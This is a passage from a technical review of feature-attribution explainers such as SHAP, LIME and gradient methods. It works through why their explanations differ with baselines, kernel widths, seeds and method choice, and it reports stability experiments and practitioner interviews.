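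The marginal numbers show which inputs the model uses, and the conditional ones show which facts about the applicant predict a low estimate. The conditional numbers would mislead her if she wanted to raise her estimate, since moving to a more expensive flat would not change it. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists nonzero attributions for features the model never uses among the conditional version's counterintuitive results. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the many versions of the Shapley value make its uniqueness theorem meaningless, which is a little strong, since the theorem still holds within any one version.

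Explainers also differ in how they credit an interaction, an effect that two features produce only together. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, use the model f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄, in which every feature averages zero. At an input where all four features equal 1, the output is 6. The marginal explanations are:

| Treatment of the interaction | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
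| Ignore it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Split it equally (Shapley) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Credit each feature with all of it | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

X₁ moves from joint last to joint first even though the model, the input and the background stay the same. Crediting each feature with the whole interaction measures how far the output would fall if only that feature were absent, which is a reasonable thing to measure. The numbers then sum to 9 because they count the interaction twice.

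Herbinger and colleagues build on *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024), which classifies explanations by how they handle absent features and interactions. They prove that two explainers that handle absent features the same way can give different explanations only because of interactions between features. If two explainers handle interactions the same way but one is marginal and the other conditional, their explanations differ because of dependence between features.

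Their remedy is to split the data into regions where these effects are small. Among inputs with X₂ = 1, the model reduces to 3X₁ + X₃ + 2X₄, and X₁ would get the value 3 in every row of the table. But X₂ never varies inside that region, so its attribution falls to zero. The explainers now agree because they compare the input with a narrower group, which also changes what the attributions measure. To agree, they must also use the same background, since two backgrounds can give different attributions even for a linear model with no interactions.

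### Narrow and wide neighbourhoods

LIME's answer depends on what counts as near the input. Suppose a model has one feature and computes f(x) = x³ − 3x, and the input is x = 0. Fit a straight line to the model's output, giving equal weight to every point within a distance a. The least-squares slope is the average of x·f(x) divided by the average of x². Over this window x⁴ averages a⁴/5 and x² averages a²/3, so the slope is

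(a⁴/5 − a²) / (a²/3) = 3a²/5 − 3.

At a = 0.5 the slope is −2.85, and at a = 3 it is +2.4. The feature therefore counts against the outcome in a narrow window and in favour of it in a wide one, and the sign changes at a ≈ 2.24. Both slopes are exact, and both reflect real changes in the output. Raising x from 0 to 0.5 lowers the output by 1.375, while raising x from 0 to 3 increases it by 18. A person who can change the feature only slightly needs the slope from the narrow window, and one who can change it a lot needs something closer to the slope from the wide window.

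The line accounts for over 99.9% of the variation in the model's output in the narrow window but only 51% in the wide one. A practitioner who sees the 51% will know that a line is a crude summary of the wide window, but one who sees only the near-perfect fit in the narrow window cannot tell that the direction reverses further out.

LIME's kernel width σ plays the same role as a, although LIME has no sharp window. With the weight exp(−D²/σ²) and altered copies spread evenly over a long range, the slope becomes 3σ²/2 − 3, which changes sign at σ ≈ 1.41. This calculation simplifies what the software does. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) analyses a similar weight, which uses distances between the original feature values, and notes that the default implementation measures distance differently.

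By default, LIME for tables divides each feature into four bins and records only whether a copy falls into the same bin as the input. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that at very large kernel widths, a feature's coefficient is the model's average output for copies in the applicant's bin minus its average for copies outside it. Two applicants in the same bins therefore get the same explanation apart from sampling noise, even if a small raise would change the model's output differently for each of them. An applicant just across a bin boundary can get a completely different explanation. At some kernel widths, a coefficient can cancel to zero.

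A width can also be too small to be useful. *s-LIME* (2022) explained a random forest trained on a wine dataset, with binning switched off. Varying the width drastically changed the explanation, and at a width of 0.1 every coefficient was zero. LIME's default penalty on large coefficients probably contributed to this. Garreau and von Luxburg note that the penalty matters more at small widths, where the copies receive little weight.

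*OptiLIME* (2020) found, on a toy dataset with one feature, that widening the kernel makes repeated runs agree more closely but the line fit the model less well. A bank that tuned the width only for consistency would therefore tend to choose a wide kernel. On the cubic above, this would give a consistently positive slope, which is wrong for any applicant who can make only a small change.

### Sampling error

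Estimation error arises when an explainer estimates a fixed target from a sample. With a background of many rows, SHAP values are the average of the values SHAP would give against each row separately. Each row is a baseline, and different rows can give very different answers, as (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) did above. The explainer usually averages over only a sample of the rows.

Suppose the true values of two features differ by 0.03, and each feature's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.4 from row to row. With n rows, each average has a standard error of 0.4/√n. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.4√2/√n. With 100 rows that is 0.057, almost twice the difference itself. The probability that the features come out in the wrong order is

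Φ(−0.03/0.057) ≈ 0.30,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,000 rows the standard error falls to 0.018 and the probability to about 5%. Someone who ran the explainer twice would see the two features swap places in about 42% of pairs with 100 rows and 9% with 1,000.

Treating the errors as independent is a simplification, because one run normally uses the same rows for both features. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, much of the noise would cancel, and the order would reverse in about 23% of runs with 100 rows. With a correlation of −0.5, it would reverse in about 33%. This fits earlier work by Yuan and colleagues, as reported by Hwang and colleagues, in which SHAP became more stable as the background grew from 100 to 1,000 rows.

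The improvement is slow because halving the error takes four times as many rows. If the true difference were 0.003 instead of 0.03, it would take about 96,000 rows to reduce reversals to 5%. If the two features were exactly tied, either order would be equally likely at any sample size, though a large sample would show that they were nearly equal.

LIME behaves similarly. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that its coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of altered copies grows, as long as the model's output is bounded and the fit has no penalty on large coefficients. Those values depend on the kernel width and the bins, however many copies the user generates. A small width also requires many more copies for an accurate estimate, so the width affects both the fixed values and the error in estimating them.

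Some shortcuts reduce variation between runs by changing the quantity being estimated. For example, one option in SHAP replaces the background rows with a few cluster averages. If the background consists of the two baselines (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), the average attributions for x₁x₂ are 1.625 and 1.375. Replacing both rows with their mean, (0.5, 0.25), gives 1.5625 and 1.3125 on every run, so rerunning would not recover the original values. Hwang and colleagues accordingly treat the background as part of what SHAP estimates.

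### Explainers as approximations of the model

The examples so far treat each method separately, but Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight methods are versions of one procedure. Each chooses a simple model g, from a class G such as linear models, that best matches the complicated model f on altered versions of the input x₀:

g* = the g in G that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over ξ drawn from Z.

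Here ξ is a random alteration drawn from the distribution Z (the neighbourhood), and ℓ is a loss that measures the mismatch between f and g. Depending on the method, g is fitted to the model's outputs or to its gradients. The coefficients of g* are the attributions.

Four of the eight methods have not appeared earlier. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and C-LIME fits a linear function to the model's outputs on such copies. Gradient × Input multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value. Occlusion sets one feature at a time to zero and records how much the model's output falls. The table groups the methods by neighbourhood and gives their attributions for x₁x₂ at (3, 1). It omits LIME's attributions because they depend on its distance measure.

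| How the method alters the input | Methods | Attributions for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Adds random noise | SmoothGrad, C-LIME, plain gradient (noise shrinking to zero) | 1 and 3 |
| Scales the whole input by a number between 0 and 1 | Integrated Gradients from zero | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Scales the whole input by a number close to 1 | Gradient × Input | 3 and 3 |
| Sets random sets of features to zero | LIME, Kernel SHAP | 1.5 and 1.5 (Kernel SHAP) |
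| Sets one feature at a time to zero | Occlusion | 3 and 3 |

SmoothGrad, which uses derivatives, and C-LIME, which uses only the model's outputs, can therefore converge to the same explanation. For the cubic, SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noise with standard deviation s, and C-LIME takes the slope of a line fitted to the noisy copies. Both converge to 3s² − 3.

The methods can disagree even about a linear model. Suppose a model adds 0.01 for each $1,000 of income and subtracts 0.05 for each late payment, and an applicant earns $30,000 and has two late payments. Methods that add noise return the coefficients, 0.01 and −0.05, which ranks late payments as more important. Han and colleagues show that the other methods return each coefficient times the feature's value, 0.30 and −0.10, which ranks income as more important.

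Han and colleagues suggest choosing a method by whether it recovers the true model when that model is simple enough. For continuous features, this criterion favours SmoothGrad, C-LIME and the plain gradient. It is a sensible check on faithfulness, but ranking features by their coefficients makes the order depend on the units. If the bank measured income in units of $10,000, the income coefficient would be 0.10 and income would rank first.

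Their "no free lunch" theorem applies to a model f that no member of G can match everywhere. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case loss that any member of G can achieve over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits f in one neighbourhood of an input x₀, its worst-case loss is at least d(f, G) in some other neighbourhood of x₀. The proof finds the input where the explanation's loss is largest and builds a neighbourhood that stretches from x₀ to that input.

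Between x = −3 and x = 3, even the best straight-line fit to the cubic has a maximum absolute error of 6.75. The line with slope −2.85 fits almost perfectly near 0, but at x = 3 it predicts −8.55 while the model outputs 18, an error of 26.55.

The theorem requires a loss that is zero only when f and g match throughout the neighbourhood. It leaves several things open:

- If f belongs to G, then d(f, G) is zero and one explanation can be correct everywhere.
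- Once somebody fixes the neighbourhood and the loss, there is a best explanation, and a method can be better or worse at finding it.
- The neighbourhood where an explanation fails may contain only inputs that nobody cares about, such as impossible loan applications.
- Some methods, including Grad-CAM, fall outside the framework.

Faithfulness tests also use a neighbourhood, and explainers that use the same one score better. Han and colleagues tested explanations of a neural network that predicts life expectancy. They scored each method by how little the output changed when they altered the features it ranked lowest. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when the test added noise to these features, and the other methods did best when it set them to zero.

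### What an attribution cannot tell its reader

An applicant who reads that her income contributed −0.20 will probably infer that a raise would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether such inferences are reliable. Its main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

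The difficulty appears even in a model whose only feature is income. Suppose the applicant earns $30,000 and has an estimate of 0.20, and the baseline is a person earning $50,000 with an estimate of 0.40. Completeness forces every such method to give income −0.20. In model A, the estimate rises steadily between those incomes, so a raise of $5,000 takes her to 0.25. In model B, it first falls to 0.15 at $35,000 and then climbs to 0.40, so the same raise lowers her estimate. The attribution is −0.20 in both cases, so she cannot tell from it which model the bank uses. Linearity extends the problem to models with more features, because a model can be a sum in which one term depends only on income.

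The theorem generalizes this to any rule for turning an attribution into a conclusion, such as "a negative number means that more income helps". The rule has a lowest probability of being right among models where more income helps, and another among models where more income hurts. These two probabilities sum to at most 1, a total that tossing a coin also reaches, with 0.5 in each case.

The theorem requires two assumptions. Some of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes the reader is asking about, as a baseline of $50,000 does when the reader asks about a $5,000 raise. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a range of behaviours elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues consider both assumptions mild, since ordinary neural networks can represent the necessary shapes.

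The result concerns worst-case guarantees, so it doesn't imply that every attribution misleads. If a bank forced its model never to lower an estimate as income rises, that would rule out model B. The constraint, not the attribution, would then assure the applicant that a raise would not hurt. Most attribution methods are reliable for linear models, and the plain gradient correctly detects whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature. The main theorem also doesn't cover methods that are not complete, such as LIME.

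Because worst cases might be rare in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a very simple family of curves with random coefficients. The sign of a complete and linear attribution gave the wrong local direction at least a quarter of the time. They then trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets and tested whether attributions could be used to predict if raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments, and in similar experiments on whether a feature mattered at all. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

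The practical alternative is to query the model directly. If an applicant asks about one raise, the bank can run the model once at $35,000 and see whether the estimate goes up. This is also how it would produce the kind of statement the Court of Justice suggested. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated queries can detect whether a feature matters as reliably as the user likes, if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. The number of runs needed rises exponentially when many features vary together. In their example with ten features, detecting a small effect with over 90% probability took roughly 20,000 runs.

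Sarpong and Commey cite this work as proof that methods will inevitably disagree, but the theorem is not about disagreement between methods. In the one-feature example, SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree exactly on −0.20, yet this agreement does not help the applicant decide whether to seek a raise. A separate result in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns the stability of rankings of correlated features when many models fit equally well.

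### What more computation can settle

Most of the choices in an explainer affect either its target or its error, and a few affect both.

| What differs between two explanations | Effect | Does more computation remove the disagreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Different random errors | Yes, except for ties |
| Number of background rows from one population | Size of the error | Yes, except for ties |
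| Number of altered copies or feature subsets | Size of the error | Yes, except for ties |
| Number of steps in Integrated Gradients | Size of the error | Yes, except for ties |
| Baseline or background population | Different target | No |
| Marginal or conditional treatment of absent features | Different target | No, unless the features are independent |
| LIME's kernel width or bins | Different target and size of the error | Only the part due to error |
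| Method | Usually a different target | Only if the methods share a target |

Using a larger background may be practical for a single applicant. In one of Hwang and colleagues' credit experiments, explaining 9,000 predictions with 100 background rows took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each. If the time grows in proportion to the number of rows, 1,000 rows would take under two minutes per refusal. A bank with millions of customers might find the total computing time too long, but it could use the larger background only for the people it refuses.

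A practitioner could apply this distinction to the applicant's two explanations. Her income's contribution is −0.20 in explanation A and −0.06 in explanation B, a gap of 0.14. Suppose both explanations came from SHAP, each using 100 rows drawn from the same population, and income's contribution had the standard deviation of 0.4 used above. The difference between the two runs would then have a standard error of 0.057, and a gap of at least 0.14 would occur by chance in about 1% of pairs of runs. The practitioner should therefore suspect that the runs used different populations, in which case using more rows would not remove the gap.

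## Experiments that change one method's hyperparameters or seed

The calculations above show that a setting or a seed can change an explanation. Researchers can measure how often this happens with real models and data by keeping the model, input and method fixed, changing one setting or only the seed, and running the explainer again. The prediction stays the same, so any difference between the explanations comes from the explainer.

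### Image heatmaps

In *SAM* (2020), Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen presented what they called the first systematic study of this kind. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four of their classifiers labelled correctly. Two of the classifiers were the ordinary networks GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The other two were robust versions with the same architectures, trained to ignore small pixel changes designed to fool a network.

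Much of the study concerned four methods. For SmoothGrad, the user chooses the number of noisy copies and the amount of noise. For LIME, the user chooses a seed, the number of altered copies and the number of superpixels. Sliding Patch, an image version of Occlusion, moves a grey square across the photograph and records how far the class score falls at each position. The user chooses the square's width. Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest area that removes the class score when blurred. Its result depends on the blur radius, the number of search steps and, if the search starts at random, the seed.

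Bansal and colleagues compared heatmaps using Spearman correlation, the correlation between their edge patterns, and the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 when the images are identical. The table gives the average SSIM between a reference heatmap and the heatmaps from other settings.

| Method and what varied | GoogLeNet | Robust GoogLeNet | ResNet | Robust ResNet |
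|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, seed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, seed | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 to 800 noisy copies | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Sliding Patch, width 5 to 53 pixels | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Sliding Patch, width 52 to 54 pixels | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

LIME's heatmaps changed most for three of the four classifiers, although only the seed varied. The same LIME runs looked much steadier under the edge-pattern measure, probably because the superpixels impose similar outlines on every heatmap.

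Sampling error explains the effect of LIME's seed, but the width of a sliding square changes what the method measures. Bansal and colleagues showed this with artificial pictures of a tennis ball on a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, squares of up to 29 pixels produced blank heatmaps, because covering so little of the ball barely changed the class score. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted region grew with the square until it was larger than the ball. A user who does not know the size of the relevant object cannot tell which width is suitable.

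Researchers usually report the average accuracy of a method's heatmaps over a dataset, which hides much of the instability. Bansal and colleagues scored each heatmap by how well it located the main object, how quickly the class score fell as they deleted the highest-ranked pixels, and how quickly it rose as they inserted those pixels into a blank image. Scores for a single photograph varied considerably. With the ordinary classifiers, the standard deviation of the localisation error across settings was about half its mean.

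A new seed makes some heatmaps score better and others worse, so the changes largely cancel in an average. If the changes are independent, averaging over 1,735 photographs shrinks them by a factor of about 42. Changing the number of superpixels probably moves many scores in the same direction, and averaging does not remove that effect. This would help explain why LIME's average insertion score varied 130.5 times as much with the number of superpixels as with the seed. Averaging does not reduce the seed's effect on a single heatmap, such as one a doctor reads for one patient.

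Robust classifiers had steadier heatmaps mainly under gradient-based methods. An ordinary network's gradient can change sharply between two nearly identical pictures, but a robust network's gradient changes much less, so averaging over even a few noisy copies gives a stable result. Sliding Patch and LIME benefited less consistently. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because robust training protects a network against changes to individual pixels, while these two methods cover whole regions. Robust training also lowered accuracy on ImageNet's validation images, from 75.59% to 56.25% for ResNet and from 68.86% to 50.94% for GoogLeNet.

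Smoothing the heatmaps of an ordinary network avoids that loss of accuracy, but it can hide differences between models. As the number of noisy copies increased, SmoothGrad's heatmaps for the ordinary ResNet became more similar to the plain gradient of the robust ResNet, with average SSIM rising by a factor of up to about 1.4, although neither network had changed.

### Repeated runs of SHAP

A list of three reasons is much shorter than a heatmap, and a reader can easily see when one of them changes. Hwang and colleagues measured how often such changes occur with SHAP on four tabular datasets, two about credit, one about income and one about diabetes. They trained five types of model, from single decision trees to FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. For each person, they ran SHAP five times with 100 background rows and a different seed each time, which gave ten pairs of explanations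 to compare.

In experiments that varied the training seed and the explainer seed separately, rerunning the explainer generally changed the explanations more than retraining the model did on the two larger datasets, and less on the two smaller ones.

The explainer seed determines the background rows but does not fully control which feature subsets Kernel SHAP samples. This matters for the German Credit dataset, where 16 features give 65,536 subsets and the explainer evaluates at most 1,024. For the other three datasets, the explainer can evaluate every subset, so the background rows should account for the differences between Kernel SHAP runs.

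An FT-Transformer gave Alice, the refused German Credit borrower whose two explanations shared no top-three feature, a 0.94 probability of being a bad credit risk. The other three runs did not settle which explanation was typical:

| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Ranks across five runs | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
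| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing credit lines | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

No two of the five runs produced the same three reasons for her refusal. Her existing credit lines ranked second in one run and eleventh in another, so a letter explaining the refusal could have named them as a main reason or left them out, depending on the run.

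Alice is an extreme case. Hwang and colleagues calculated that a reference model of noisy rankings would produce at least as much disagreement as her five runs only 0.2% of the time, compared with 68% for the median person in the same dataset. For that median person, three features each ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs. A typical German Credit applicant would therefore get much the same reasons from most runs.

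### How much disagreement counts as large

Hwang and colleagues scored pairs of explanations by straight-line distance, by Jaccard distance on the top three features, and by rank-biased overlap (RBO), which compares whole rankings but gives more weight to the top. Let o_ℓ be the share of features that two top-ℓ lists have in common. With d features,

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(ℓ−1) o_ℓ + p^d, where p = 1 − 1/d

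and the sum runs from ℓ = 1 to d. For explanations A and B of the refused loan applicant, the overlaps are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1 and 1, and p is 0.8. RBO is then about 0.88, and the corresponding distance, 1 − RBO, is 0.12. If the lists had differed only because the top two features swapped places, the distance would have been 0.20. A swap of the bottom two would have given 0.03.

Hwang and colleagues judge whether such a distance is large by comparing it with the distance that a specified random process would produce. For straight-line distance, they use a Dirichlet model, which randomly divides a total attribution of 0.4 among the features, with 60% to 80% of it going on average to the top third of them. The reference is the typical distance between two independent splits.

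For rankings, the reference comes from a Mallows model, which makes noisy copies of one central ranking. Each pair of features reversed in a copy multiplies that copy's probability by q, a number between 0.3 and 0.5, so copies with many reversals are rare. The reference is the average distance between two copies over 20,000 draws. For both models, the threshold is the lowest reference value across the parameters tested.

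By straight-line distance, the share of pairs above the threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model at 100 background rows. The rank-based results for FT-Transformer with randomly chosen rows were very different:

| Dataset | Features | People explained | Pairs above the top-three threshold | Pairs with a different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 198 | 28% | 4.4% |
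| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 8 | 9,192 | 24% | Not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | 49% | 42.9% |

For 67.7% of borrowers in Give Me Some Credit, the five runs did not all rank the same feature first. By RBO, 23% to 42% of pairs exceeded the threshold for three of the five model types.

The gap between 0% and 49% arises partly because the distance threshold is much harder to reach than the Jaccard threshold. Replacing one of three features already gives a Jaccard distance of 0.5, above the threshold of about 0.3, so the 49% is the share of pairs in which two runs gave different sets of three features. For ten features, the distance threshold is about 0.125 by the formula from Hwang and colleagues. Explanations of Give Me Some Credit predictions with random rows were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from the explanation that used all the training data,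 so two runs could differ by at most about 0.02 on average.

Hwang and colleagues also chose the parameters of both reference models to roughly match the explanations they observed, and they describe the models as yardsticks rather than significance tests. A bank that wants to know how often its letters would change can use the top-three percentages without accepting either reference model.

Letters that give more reasons would change more often. For FT-Transformer on German Credit, the set of top two features differed in 14.3% of pairs, and the set of top five differed in 45.7%. Both figures are averages over four ways of choosing the background.

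Checking only borderline cases could miss unstable explanations. Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions, with a probability of at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, with uncertain ones between 0.4 and 0.6. Explanations of uncertain predictions generally varied more, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations of confident predictions varied more for several types of model. This is possibly because attributions for confident predictions can be small and close together, so a little noise is enough to reorder them.

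The most frequent changes occurred in a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, where the top three features differed in 78% to 84% of pairs. The explainer again evaluated only 1,024 feature subsets, a tiny fraction of those possible, and kept only ten features in each explanation. The number of features in the dataset may therefore not be the only cause of the changes.

### Larger and more compact backgrounds

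If sampling error causes these changes, more background rows should reduce them. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, tested this with a neural network that predicts death among intensive-care patients. For each background size from 100 to 1,000 rows, they drew 100 random backgrounds and recomputed the SHAP values of 13,476 admissions. Summed over all the variables, the variance between draws was about 13 times smaller with 1,000 rows than with 100, which is fairly close to the factor of ten that sampling theory predicts.

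The rankings improved less. Yuan and colleagues ranked the variables by their total absolute attribution over all patients, divided the ranking into quarters and compared the quarters between draws. The average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.868 to 0.924. A stricter score, based on whether the same variables appear next to each other in the same order, rose from 0.432 to 0.644. The top and bottom quarters were more stable than the middle two. These rankings are for the whole model, so they could look stable even if the rankings for individual patients changed.

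Hwang and colleagues measured the effect on individuals. For FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top-three sets fell from 49% with 100 background rows to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows reduced it to about zero. On German Credit, about 9% to 13% of pairs still differed for the neural networks with all 790 training rows. Using all the training rows gives every run the same background, so the sampling of feature subsets presumably caused the remaining differences, and a bank would have to evaluate more subsets to remove them.

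Choosing 100 rows with CTE, a method that selects rows that together resemble the full dataset, helped less reliably. It reduced the share of pairs with different leading features from 42.9% to 32.0% on Give Me Some Credit, but the share rose slightly on German Credit and Diabetes.

K-Means backgrounds, which replace the training rows with 100 cluster representatives that need not match any real person, gave much steadier results, with hardly any difference between repeated runs. But when Hwang and colleagues compared K-Means explanations on Give Me Some Credit with those computed from the full training data, the top three differed in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the type of model. For the decision tree, they differed in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with randomly chosen rows. The decision tree gives the cleanest comparison because some of the neural-network results came from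 separate runs whose model outputs differed slightly.

As with the average of two baselines, these differences come from estimating a different target, not from estimation error. An auditor who only reran the explainer would still rate K-Means above random rows. If the bank had said it compared applicants with its actual customers, most of the decision-tree explanations would give a different set of reasons than that comparison produces.

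### Repeated runs of LIME

LIME needs no background rows, but it draws its altered copies at random. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) used LIME and Kernel SHAP to explain a random forest's income predictions for 120 people. Patel ran LIME five times with 5,000 altered copies and Kernel SHAP three times with 1,500 feature subsets. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats. The comparison may favor SHAP, because its runs appear to have shared 40 background rows, whereas Hwang and colleagues drew new rows for each seed. The two methods also had different computing budgets.

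Repeated runs with different seeds also help researchers avoid mistaking noise for a real effect. Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age bracket and checked whether this changed the attribution for age more than a new seed alone would. It did for SHAP under all six ways of forming the brackets, but for LIME under only two.

LIME looked steadier in *Inpainting Insights* (2026), which ran it ten times on each of 100 images, using the same superpixels but new altered copies each time. Kendall's W for the order of the ten highest-weighted superpixels averaged 0.889, where 1 means identical rankings. That corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of about 0.88 between two runs. This is much higher than the SSIM values of 0.56 and 0.59 that Bansal and colleagues found for ordinary classifiers, but W ignores changes in the size of the weights that leave their order unchanged.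 Keeping the superpixels fixed also left out a setting that had a large effect on LIME's average accuracy in the earlier study.

Rerunning LIME with new seeds does not show the effect of its kernel width, which stays the same unless the user changes it. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that the default width in the original code is three-quarters of the square root of the number of features, which is 1.68 for the loan applicant's five features and 3.35 for a model with twenty. The default does not depend on how sharply the model's output bends near the applicant, so even if every run at that width agreed, a narrower kernel could still reverse a sign, as it did for the cubic function.

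### When every run agrees

Rerunning an explainer with a different seed or hyperparameters shows how much an arbitrary choice can change the reasons a person receives. If the reasons change, a bank has no basis for presenting one run as the definitive explanation. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the range of results from several runs. Getting the same reasons each time does not show whether they answer the applicant's question.

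*Regional Explanations* (2026) approaches this problem with artificial models in which the relevant features are known for every input. One model outputs X₁ + X₂ when X₆ is zero or negative and X₃ + X₄ when X₆ is positive. The features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1.

For an input with X₁ = 0.2, X₃ = 1, X₆ = −0.5 and zeros elsewhere, the model adds X₁ and X₂ and outputs 0.2. It doesn't use X₃, yet X₃ has the largest exact Shapley value, at 0.25, compared with −0.20 for X₆ and 0.15 for X₁. This happens because X₆ is positive in half of the comparison population, and the model uses X₃ for that half.

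These numbers involve no sampling, so they are the same on every run. They correctly divide the difference between this output and the population average among the features. But if the input described a person who could not change X₆, no change to X₃ would affect her result. Comparing the numbers with another method's attributions might alert a practitioner to this. Occlusion, for example, sets one feature at a time to zero, and it gives X₃ an attribution of 0 and X₁ the full 0.2.

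## Experiments and interviews that compare different methods

Many practitioners already compare methods. Krishna and colleagues studied what practitioners find in a widely cited paper, first posted in 2022 and published in revised form in 2024, which is the source of the agreement scores used above. They interviewed data scientists, measured how much six methods disagree, and asked 25 people to choose between conflicting explanations.

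### What data scientists reported

The 25 interviewees worked for technology and financial companies in the United States. All used methods such as LIME, SHAP and gradients in their daily work, partly to explain models to customers and managers. Twenty-two (88%) said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) said they often run into disagreement between methods.

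*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) attributes the 84% figure to a large study of practitioners, but it describes 21 people in two industries. The figure probably does not hold for practitioners who run only one method, because they would not see methods disagree.

Most interviewees look at the five to ten highest-ranked features. Besides differences in top features, signs and order, 16 of the 25 counted two explanations as disagreeing if they reversed the order of particular features the interviewee cared about. One interviewee often checks whether salary matters more than credit score in loan approvals. Explanations A and B for the refused applicant disagree in this way, because they rank income and late payments in opposite orders.

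Almost all the interviewees refused to compare raw values across methods, but one said that the explanations should at least agree on the most important features and their order. However, methods that measure different quantities can also rank the features differently, as they did for the linear model of income and late payments.

### Six methods on the same predictions

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. They used two tabular datasets, a collection of news articles and a set of photographs:

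- COMPAS is a commercial program that US judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The dataset describes 4,937 defendants by seven features, including age, race and number of prior crimes, and the models predict whether COMPAS rates a defendant as high risk.
- German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features.
- AG News contains sentences from news articles, which a model sorts into four topics. The features are words.
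- The photographs are 1,449 images from PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection that comes with outlines of the objects in each picture.

The researchers trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees on the tabular data. They used a recurrent network to classify the news and ResNet-18 to classify the photographs.

Before comparing methods, they increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much. For the tabular data in the published version, they judged this by ranks and agreement scores as well as distance. That matters because the top features can change even when the distance is small, as Hwang and colleagues found for SHAP. The remaining disagreement between methods should therefore come mostly from differences in what they measure.

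For the neural network trained on COMPAS, some pairs of methods disagreed much more than others. Most of the 15 pairs had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, meaning that features near the top of one method's ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other's.

Feature agreement was somewhat higher than rank agreement, and so was pairwise rank agreement, the share of feature pairs that two explanations put in the same order. Part of the difference arises because both scores would be higher than rank agreement even for random explanations. The lists contained five of the seven features, so any two of them must share at least three, and two random lists would share 71% on average. Random rankings would also put half of all pairs in the same order, but they would give a feature the same position only one time in seven.

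On the tabular data, Krishna and colleagues found that the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, whichever score, model or list length they used. Both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second. The theory predicts this pattern even for a linear model, provided that Integrated Gradients starts from zero.

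Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues suggest that more features leave more room for different rankings. Under rank agreement, chance is again part of the reason, since random rankings of 20 features match on average in one position out of 20. For the published version, they added two datasets with 54 and 128 features and compared rank correlations, whose expected value under chance does not fall as features are added. They found no drastic change as the number of features rose from 7 to 128, though on the largest dataset LIME and Kernel SHAP correlated much less with the other methods.

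Explanations of the neural network also disagreed at least as much as those of the logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a complex model is harder to approximate, so different methods make different errors. The methods may also disagree when each correctly calculates its own target, because curves and interactions in a model can make those targets differ more. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities because it has no known right answers.

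### News text and photographs

On AG News, Krishna and colleagues compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was under 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so typically at most about one of the 11 words held the same position in both lists.

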